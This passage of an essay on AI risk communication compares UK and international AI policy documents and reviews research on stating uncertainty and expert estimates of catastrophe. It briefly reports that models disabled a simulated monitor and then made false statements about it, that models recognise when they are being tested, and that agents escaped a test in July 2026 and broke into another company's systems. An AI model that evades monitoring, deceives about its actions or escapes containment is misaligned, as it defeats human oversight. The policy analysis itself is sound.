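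The best-known plan for adoption is the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Ministers published it in January 2025 and agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations. Clifford worries most that Britain will miss out and become an "AI taker" that depends on technology made elsewhere. He writes that the government must protect people from the most significant risks of AI, but he does not discuss those risks individually. Instead, he recommends that the government continue to support and expand the Institute. He also recommends that regulators publish a yearly account of how they have enabled innovation and growth through AI.

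| Subject | Trends report, December 2025 | Action plan, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help with cyberattacks | Main subject | Leaves to the Institute |
| AI's help with biological and chemical weapons | Main subject | Leaves to the Institute |
| Systems that act on their own or escape control | Main subject | Leaves to the Institute |
| Safeguards that users can defeat | Main subject | Leaves to the Institute |
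| AI's influence on people's views and feelings | Main subject | Not a main subject |
| Britain falling behind in AI | Not a main subject | Main subject |
| Biased decisions | Not a main subject | Brief mention of marginalised groups |

This division is sensible for most of the first four rows. Clifford was advising ministers on data centres, skills and public services, and they could ask the AI Security Institute about biological weapons. The public was in a weaker position, because leaving a risk to another body works for them only if that body publishes what it knows. According to the Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. For most of 2025, therefore, anyone could read the full case for adopting AI but only part of the test results.

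Weak safeguards are a harder case, because they matter to anyone deciding how to use AI. A company that connects an AI agent to its customer records needs to know that an outsider may be able to prompt the agent to misbehave. This risk is a good reason to limit what the agent can open, but not to reject the agent. If the government urges businesses to adopt such tools without mentioning the risk, it leaves out the fact they most need to adopt them well.

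The last row shows a different problem, which is that both bodies can neglect the same risk. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the Institute's name and announced that the Institute would not focus on bias. Other British regulators deal with discrimination and the use of personal data, but someone who read only these two documents would learn little about bias, one of the most familiar immediate harms of AI.

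The Institute also lacks the legal protection that Parliament gave the Food Standards Agency. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and could change its name and priorities without one. In this respect it is more like the agriculture ministry's veterinary laboratory than the food agency, but unlike the laboratory, it now publishes detailed and sometimes awkward findings. In October 2026, for example, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of freely downloadable biological models made them safer, but that people might be able to undo this by training the models further.

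### The safety report and the summit declarations

The international example pairs a report by scientists with two declarations by governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on AI's use in crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It also covers unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to people's ability to decide for themselves.

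The declarations came from a series of summits held at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union jointly warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI. Neither of the two latest declarations contains a comparable warning. The table compares the risks each document names.

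| Risk | Safety report, 2026 | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Only "potential security aspects" |
| Loss of control over AI | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation and false information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes | Only through retraining |
| Energy and natural resources | No chapter | Yes | Yes |
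| A few companies dominating the market | No chapter | Yes | No |

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mainly with work, energy use, international cooperation and wider access to AI. Its priorities include making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and avoiding market concentration, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The statement praises the earlier summits for their work on safety but does not explain what that work was meant to prevent. It came a year before this edition of the safety report and could not have included its findings, but the first edition, which appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, also covered the three dangers at the top of the table.

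Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the summit statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, by contrast, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

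A year later both countries endorsed a declaration that said even less about danger. The text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, including China, and two international organisations. It calls for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and for voluntary measures led by industry, but does not identify any attack, accident or misuse. It supports retraining workers without mentioning that people might lose their jobs to AI. It also calls for raising public awareness of AI's capabilities, but does not mention its limits. The only drawback it describes at all plainly is AI's growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

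The organisers could defend this as a division of work. Governments had commissioned the scientists to describe the dangers, and the summit was meant to discuss how poorer countries could share the benefits. Lack of access is a serious problem for a country with few computers and expensive electricity, and wealthy countries had dominated the earlier discussions. A vague text also attracts more signatures, as the 2023 extinction statement did. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same document, even a weak one, has some value.

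This defence works less well for governments than it would for a farmer choosing a crop-planning app. Ministers decide whether to require tests, prepare for cyberattacks or restrict dangerous biological tools, and these decisions are often linked to decisions about access. The declaration favours open-source applications and wider use of AI in science. A government that follows this advice will have to decide which biological models scientists may release for anyone to download, and it cannot decide sensibly without considering how they could be misused. The safety report covers misuse, but the declaration does not refer readers to it.

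The safety report also leaves things out. Its second edition concentrates on risks that emerge from the most capable systems, and no longer has sections on energy use and market concentration. A reader who wants a full list of AI's risks needs both documents, though energy use is much easier to learn about from other sources than the results of biological tests.

### Irrelevant risks, missing risks and denials

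These cases show that "leaving out a risk" can mean three different things. The risk may be irrelevant to the reader's decision, it may be relevant but missing, or the body may go further and deny that the risk exists.

A risk is relevant if a reasonable reader who learned of it would decide differently or take a precaution. A health ministry's guide to software that writes up doctors' notes must therefore say that the software sometimes makes up things patients never said, because a doctor who knows this will check the notes before signing them. The guide can leave out biological weapons, since a doctor who refuses the software makes nobody safer from them.

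Whether a risk is relevant to someone can depend on the document. If the ministry publishes a general account of what AI will mean for the country and asks for the public's views, it is addressing the doctor as a voter. The dangers she cannot avoid by changing her software are then among those she most needs to hear about. A promotional body can therefore leave more risks out of a user guide than out of a national strategy.

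A denial is worse than either kind of omission because it contradicts whoever is giving the warning. None of the AI documents compared here denies a risk. President Trump came closer in September 2026 when he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", although he was attacking the people who wanted limits more than any claim about danger. The 1990 statement that everyone could safely eat beef was in effect a denial, even though its author believed it. He presented a scientific judgement that the risk was remote as if it meant there was no risk.

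Whether leaving out a risk amounts to denying it depends on what people expect. If a body has a duty to report dangers, or has always done so, people will take its silence to mean there is no danger. The AI Security Institute would mislead people if it stopped publishing on biological weapons without explanation, but nobody would draw any conclusion if a tourist board never mentioned them.

### For and against dividing the roles

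Expertise is the most practical reason to divide the roles. The Institute has tested more than 30 leading models, and officials who help small firms buy software could not repeat that work or explain it well. If they tried, they might exaggerate the danger or describe it confusingly. In 1995, many British doctors had to answer patients' questions about the contraceptive pill before they had seen the evidence, which did little to help those patients.

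A clear mandate also makes failure easier to identify. If the Food Standards Agency misses a danger in food, Parliament knows whom to question, while a ministry responsible for both safety and growth can claim it was balancing them. Separating the two aims prevents a ministry from trading safety for growth without outsiders seeing how much of each was exchanged.

An official body that lists possible catastrophes in every guide would probably deter some useful adoption and do little to prevent those catastrophes, especially where another body has already warned the people who can act.

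The case against starts from how people interpret silence. In economic theory, a sensible buyer who notices that a seller has kept quiet about quality should assume the worst, but real people are often less suspicious. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films, some of which the distributors had withheld from critics before opening. Withholding a film raised its American box office revenue by 10 to 30 percent. Many people evidently failed to guess that the distributor was hiding a bad film, and audiences tended to come away disappointed.

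*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a similar result from a laboratory game. One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it, and the other had to guess it. Players usually hid low numbers, but the guessers did not allow for this enough and guessed too high. Government plans differ greatly from films and games, and people may trust officials more or less than film distributors. Still, both studies suggest that readers will tend to underestimate a danger that a plan omits, unless something prompts them to wonder what is missing.

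The other harm comes later, when people find out and may start to doubt true statements by the same body and by others. Phillips found that BSE damaged confidence in official statements about risk in general, which suggests that one ministry's reassurance can lead some people to stop listening to a separate safety agency. The Institute therefore has an interest in how its own department promotes AI. If a business suffers a serious attack through an AI tool that the government encouraged it to buy, learning that another part of the department had published a report on the subject is unlikely to placate its owners.

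Dividing the roles seems better than combining them, but only if the warning body can publish freely and the promoting body tells people that the warning body exists. A guide for small firms could meet the second condition in two sentences, by saying that it covers the everyday use of AI and that the Institute publishes its findings on wider dangers separately. This would deter far fewer people than describing those dangers, and nobody could later complain that the government had kept the findings from them.

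### Would the policy survive an announcement?

Moral philosophers have a test for arrangements of this kind, usually called the publicity test. A policy passes if it would still work, and people could still accept it, after those who follow it announced what they were doing and why.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who thought that acts were right if they produced the most happiness, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to teach one set of people openly what it would be wrong to teach others. He also thought that an act that would be wrong in public might be right if done in secret, and added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

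Sidgwick's argument is the strongest defence of the reassurance about beef. If the public would have panicked and the danger was remote, a comforting statement might have produced more happiness than an accurate one. The philosopher Bernard Williams later mocked this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", because it suits colonial officials who think they know better than the people they govern. The beef crisis points to a more practical weakness, which is that officials have to be right about both the danger and the public's reaction, and have to keep the policy quiet for as long as it matters. The government was wrong about the danger and could not hide the deaths.

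John Rawls took the opposite view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. The principles had to serve as a "public conception of justice", which everyone would know and know that others accepted. Rawls was writing about the foundations of a society, but the requirement extends naturally to government communication, since citizens cannot hold officials to a policy they are not allowed to know about. Sissela Bok applied a similar idea to deception in *Lying* (1978). She asked which lies could be justified to reasonable people, including people who see the matter from the side of the deceived. She insisted that the liar's own conscience was not enough, because liars are too easily persuaded by their own excuses.

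The test separates the omissions fairly well. Suppose a ministry announces: "Our guides for small firms leave out biological weapons, because your choice of software does not affect them. The Institute publishes its findings here." Few firms would object, and the guides would be as useful as before. Suppose instead it announces: "We leave out how easily people can trick AI agents, because you might buy fewer of them." Firms would stop trusting the guides. The second policy works only while nobody knows about it, which is a good reason not to adopt it.

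A public body can defend some secrecy openly. The Institute can withhold instructions for defeating the safeguards it tests, because it can announce that it does so and explain why, and most people would want them withheld. But it has to publish its rule for deciding what to withhold. By contrast, it is hard to imagine the agriculture ministry telling the public in 1987 that it was limiting what vets could disclose about BSE, partly out of concern for exports.

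A policy can also pass the test too easily. Immanuel Kant, who proposed an early version of it in 1795, pointed out that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss safety, and the Indian government openly chose impact as the theme of its own summit. But people in countries that import their AI, and had little say in either decision, bear some of the risks that the declarations leave out. Bok's version is more demanding because it requires that those people could reasonably accept the omission. They might well accept a summit devoted to access, since many of them want it. It would be harder to persuade them that their governments had good reason to call for AI to spread everywhere without mentioning the scientists' report on its dangers, published about two weeks earlier.

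## Whether a warning should state its uncertainty

British ministers played down their own scientists' doubts when they told people that beef was safe. A body that warns about AI can make the opposite mistake and present a possible catastrophe as certain. Stating the uncertainty avoids both mistakes, but many scientists and officials fear that audiences will take it as a sign of ignorance. Experiments with ordinary statistics suggest that numerical ranges reduce trust only slightly, and less than vague phrases do. It is less clear how far this applies to AI catastrophe, where the probabilities are themselves disputed judgements.

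### What admitting doubt gains and risks

The simplest argument for stating uncertainty is accuracy. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction range from zero to well over 50%, so anyone who announces that AI will or will not destroy humanity claims knowledge that researchers do not have.

Stating uncertainty may also protect trust if the danger never appears. Ten years without a catastrophe would discredit an organization that had predicted one in that time, but not an organization that had put the chance at 10 percent. An organization that issues ten unrelated warnings at 10 percent each should expect about one to come true, and there is a 35 percent chance that none will. The public can judge such an organization on its whole record. But people may see the percentages as an excuse prepared in advance, since an organization that gives only low probabilities is never clearly wrong.

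Stating uncertainty can also help people choose. For the invented safety institute discussed earlier, a warning is worth giving only if the danger has more than a 4 percent chance of being real. If its experts' estimates run from 5 to 15 percent, the warning is worth giving whichever expert is right. If they run from 1 to 15 percent, the decision depends on which expert is right, so the institute has a reason to investigate further. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* gives a similar example from medicine. Patients who hear that a drug has a 10 to 70 percent chance of easing their chronic pain may still be quite sure they want it.

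The main fear about stating uncertainty is that audiences will blame it on the speaker's incompetence. Some researchers have argued that being more open about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. Doctors worry about confusing their patients, and journalists often leave uncertainty out.

Another fear is that stating uncertainty will delay action. A company that wants no new rules can quote a warning's caveats as proof that nobody knows enough to act. *Broad Medical Uncertainty* mentions speculation that uncertainty about environmental safety makes people less willing to take environmental action. A body that issues warnings can partly address this by naming the steps that would be worth taking even if the lowest serious estimate of the risk were correct. For example, requiring companies to report incidents is a much smaller burden than banning a technology, so a much smaller risk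 would justify it.

### Numerical ranges and vague hedges

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, to test whether stating uncertainty reduces trust (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The control group in the unemployment version read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Another group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group also read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Both additions made people see the number as less certain, but only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the number, by 0.75 standard deviations. It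 also reduced trust in the writers of the official report, by 0.28 standard deviations.

The researchers then pooled all four online experiments. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| What the text added | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range around the central figure | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| A statement that the figure could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

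The verbal statement may have done worse because it was less informative. Someone who reads "somewhat higher or lower" learns that the number may be wrong but not by how much, so they have reason to trust the number less.

Small changes in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in the figure, although the top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. Giving only the range did lower trust, and so did writing "±99,000". The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers did not notice that it expressed doubt. Readers of a warning that gives "an estimated 10 percent" therefore probably won't realize that the figure is uncertain.

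The fourth experiment used migration, a subject on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. This is mildly encouraging for warnings about AI, which is also becoming a partisan subject.

On 15 October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect of stating uncertainty in a live BBC News article about the labour market. The website randomly showed readers one of three versions. In the first, unemployment had risen to 3.9%. The second changed this to "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain than readers of the first version did, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much.

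This is good evidence that a range does not damage trust in a routine statistic, because people were reading real news on a site they had chosen to visit. But the range was narrow, and the readers already trusted the statisticians highly (5.3 out of 7 on average), a level of trust that few bodies that warn about AI can expect.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later reported a similar result for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.

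All these figures described the present or the past. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people tend to distinguish between facts that someone could in principle look up and events that have not happened yet. People also generally dislike uncertainty when deciding about the future, as they must when responding to a warning about AI. *Broad Medical Uncertainty* cites mixed evidence on health risks, with some studies finding that ranges reduced understanding, made the risk seem larger or made the source less credible. A warning about AI has more in common with a health risk than with an unemployment rate, so the small effects in these experiments may understate the harm of stating uncertainty in such a warning.

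### A 30 percent risk and an unclear one

Besides affecting trust, a range can change what people do. Economists call a situation ambiguous when people do not know the probability of a bad outcome, and many people avoid ambiguous choices more than risky ones with known odds. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tested this with 610 people on a simulated shopping site.

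Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise the basket, which raised its value to 35. To use the AI, some had to share their gender, age and income range, and others had to share their answers to questions about their attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing. This data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more in the next stage. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so a leak cost 60 cents.

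Half of the participants knew that the probability of a leak was 30 percent. The others knew only that it lay between 10 and 50 percent. In each half, a comparison group faced, instead of a leak, the same probability of a random 30-coin surcharge. The table shows how many people in each group chose the AI.

| Stated probability | Random surcharge | Leak of attitudes | Leak of gender, age and income |
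|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

When people knew the odds, the threat of a leak deterred no more of them than an equally expensive surcharge did. A 30 percent risk could still reduce adoption, but this comparison would not show it because every group faced some risk of losing money. About half of the participants turned down the AI, even though at a 30 percent risk it was worth 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket.

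When the odds were unclear, the threat of a leak reduced use of the AI. The surcharge group faced the same range of odds and used the AI at least as much, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the drop. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people assumed the worst. At 50 percent the two baskets have the same average value, so even a slight dislike of leaks would be enough to decide the choice. The result for attitudes was barely significant (P = 0.048) and needs repeating, but the result for gender, age and income is stronger.

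The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that ranges are almost harmless. A shopper can fully trust a company that admits to a risk of 10 to 50 percent and still decide not to take the risk. The range also had no central figure. "Most likely 30 percent, but possibly anywhere from 10 to 50" might have put off fewer people, but the experiment didn't test that wording.

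The result applies best to warnings about immediate harms. The supplier of an AI tool can measure how often the tool leaks data or makes mistakes, and publishing the rate may deter fewer customers than writing that "errors may occur". Participants also bid for a label guaranteeing that a second AI system would not leak their data. On average they offered about 15 coins, enough to cover the whole advantage of using the AI, which suggests that people value having a danger removed as well as described.

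Warnings of catastrophe differ from the warning in the experiment. The experimenters knew the probability of a leak was 30 percent because they had set it, but nobody can honestly give a probability for extinction. A shopper could avoid the leak by choosing the other basket, whereas giving up chatbots makes a person hardly any safer from a catastrophe. The experiment also measured whether people used a product, not whether they supported caution. Vague warnings of catastrophe may deter people from using AI for no good reason, but a choice worth 60 cents is weak evidence of how many people they deter.

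### How the International AI Safety Report handles doubt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had to describe both kinds of danger to governments that might act on it. It mostly grades the evidence in words. It calls the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity robust, and says that the evidence on some future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

They also distinguish whether a harm happens from how common it is. For example, criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how widespread it is are limited. On human judgement, they cite a study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of working with AI, and call for more research. They describe the evidence on AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship or romance) as early and mixed. They call the idea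 that weakened human judgement could spread through whole institutions "highly speculative".

These verbal grades describe the quality of the evidence, whereas the vague hedges that lowered trust in the experiments concerned how far a particular number might be wrong. Van der Bles and colleagues left the effects of describing evidence quality for future research.

The report describes disagreement most usefully when it discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme sacrifice. Some experts consider this implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could end in extinction. The report traces the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them.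 Readers can then watch for evidence on each question. However, "some experts" could mean 5 percent of them or 50, so the report would be more informative if it gave numbers.

The writers also describe the conditions behind alarming results. In one laboratory study, AI models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". A warning that left out the instruction would be less accurate, though more frightening.

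The report describes an "evidence dilemma" about acting too early or too late, but does not settle it because it makes no policy recommendations. It explains that evidence is slow to arrive because scientists cannot reliably predict how new models will behave and companies keep much of what they know private. More research may make models easier to predict, and a law requiring disclosure could quickly reduce the uncertainty caused by company secrecy. A warning that says only "the risk is uncertain" omits the fact that companies could clear up part of the uncertainty themselves.

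A warning should also include the date of its evidence, because even careful statements about AI go out of date. The report covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good reason to check whether that conclusion still holds, although it was not loss of control in the report's sense.

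### What a published probability means

There are no earlier AI catastrophes to count, so an expert who gives a 5 percent risk is expressing a degree of belief. The expert finds the outcome about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of twenty.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years of some starting point. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

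| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A headline about a "10 percent risk" would be correct only for the bottom right-hand cell. The median is also just the middle answer, so it does not show how far the experts disagreed. The best picture of that disagreement comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, described the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon".

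In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5 percent, which defenders of extinction warnings often cite. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent and that the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large figures. If five experts answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 70 percent, for example, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 19.2 percent. When a body weighs whether to warn, using the survey's mean instead of its median more than triples the expected gain. A body that quotes only one of them should at least say which it is.

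Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models and found much closer agreement. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement is not independent support for the 10 percent figure, because the models learned from human writing, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may conclude that experts agree far more than they do.

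The definition of catastrophe changes the estimate even more than the choice of average does. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is at least twelve times the estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results if nothing changed. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the study, explains that this meant within five years, and that a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The two surveys define catastrophe differently, so readers who assume they measure the same thing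 will badly misjudge one of them.

The wording of a question can change people's estimates even when its meaning barely changes. Grace and colleagues asked different researchers three similar questions about extinction, and the median answers were 5 or 10 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the survey's median date for human-level AI moved by about 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead. In a separate study of college graduates, changing how the question was asked moved estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of almost a million. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* attributed this to asking for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among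 experts, most of whom already had considered views on the subject, and among practised forecasters, who are more used to reasoning about probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee did not say how much smaller.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term predictions, gave 0.38 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who attend a talk on existential risk are not a representative sample, and the organisers had changed the question's wording.

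The estimates still have some value. Averages of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, as Grace and colleagues point out, and almost all these groups put the risk far above what people would accept from an aircraft. But the figures are much better evidence for "experts take this seriously and disagree about how likely it is" than for any particular percentage.

### One risk in three wordings

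The risk in the 2026 survey, that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity this century, can serve as an example. A flat alarm might read:

> Advanced AI will kill hundreds of millions of people unless we stop it now.

A flat reassurance might read:

> Advanced AI is safe. Talk of a global catastrophe is science fiction.

A statement that includes its uncertainty has to be longer:

> Advanced AI could kill more than a tenth of humanity this century. In a mid-2026 survey of experts, the middle estimate of the chance of this was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. These are judgements, because nothing like this has happened before. One reason for concern is that AI agents escaped from a closed test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. Experts disagree widely. In 2023, nine in ten AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction or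 a similar disaster lay between 0 and 70 percent. The estimate should rise if AI systems evade monitoring in everyday use or keep running when people try to shut them down. It should fall if developers can show that they reliably prevent such behaviour. Giving up chatbots will not make you much safer, but you can ask your representatives whether they support independent testing and compulsory reporting of incidents.

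The alarm and the reassurance both present the outcome as certain. The alarm also includes a demand that somebody "stop it" but no explanation of who should or how, and the reassurance gives lawmakers no reason to prepare.

The long version has weaknesses too. Readers may take "2 percent" and "10 percent" as the lowest and highest possible values, although they are middle estimates for two different futures. The statement therefore also needs the much wider spread of individual answers, even though that spread comes from an older survey with a different question. The condition for lowering the estimate is also harder to meet than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

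The evidence for the features of the long version is uneven.

| Feature | Experimental support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A range with a central figure | Van der Bles and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues found little or no loss of trust | Statistics about the present, not forecasts |
| The grounds for concern | Focus groups responded better to an account of the break-in than to worried executives | Small groups, and other parts of the script changed |
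| Disagreement among experts | Not tested in the experiments described here | – |
| What would change the estimate | Not tested in the experiments described here | – |
| What the reader can do | Roniger's readers supported a regulator more if they thought regulation would work; Erlei and colleagues' participants would pay to remove a risk | A correlation in one study, a small purchase in the other |

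The case for the two untested features therefore rests on argument. Leaving out the disagreement would mislead people about how much anyone knows. Saying what would change the estimate lets people check later whether the body revised its view when it should have, which may matter more for trust than the original number. Van der Bles and colleagues measured trust within minutes of reading, before the number could be proved wrong, so their results cannot show whether openness preserves trust in a body after a false alarm. A better test would randomly assign people to the three wordings, tell them weeks later that a predicted danger had not appeared, and measure whether they believed the next warning.

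Most people will see only a headline or a single post. A shorter version could read: "Experts' middle estimates of the risk that AI kills over a tenth of humanity this century are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, but they disagree widely." The text beneath would have to supply the grounds and the advice. With the estimates and the disagreement, the short version is 12 words longer than the 2023 extinction statement, which had neither.
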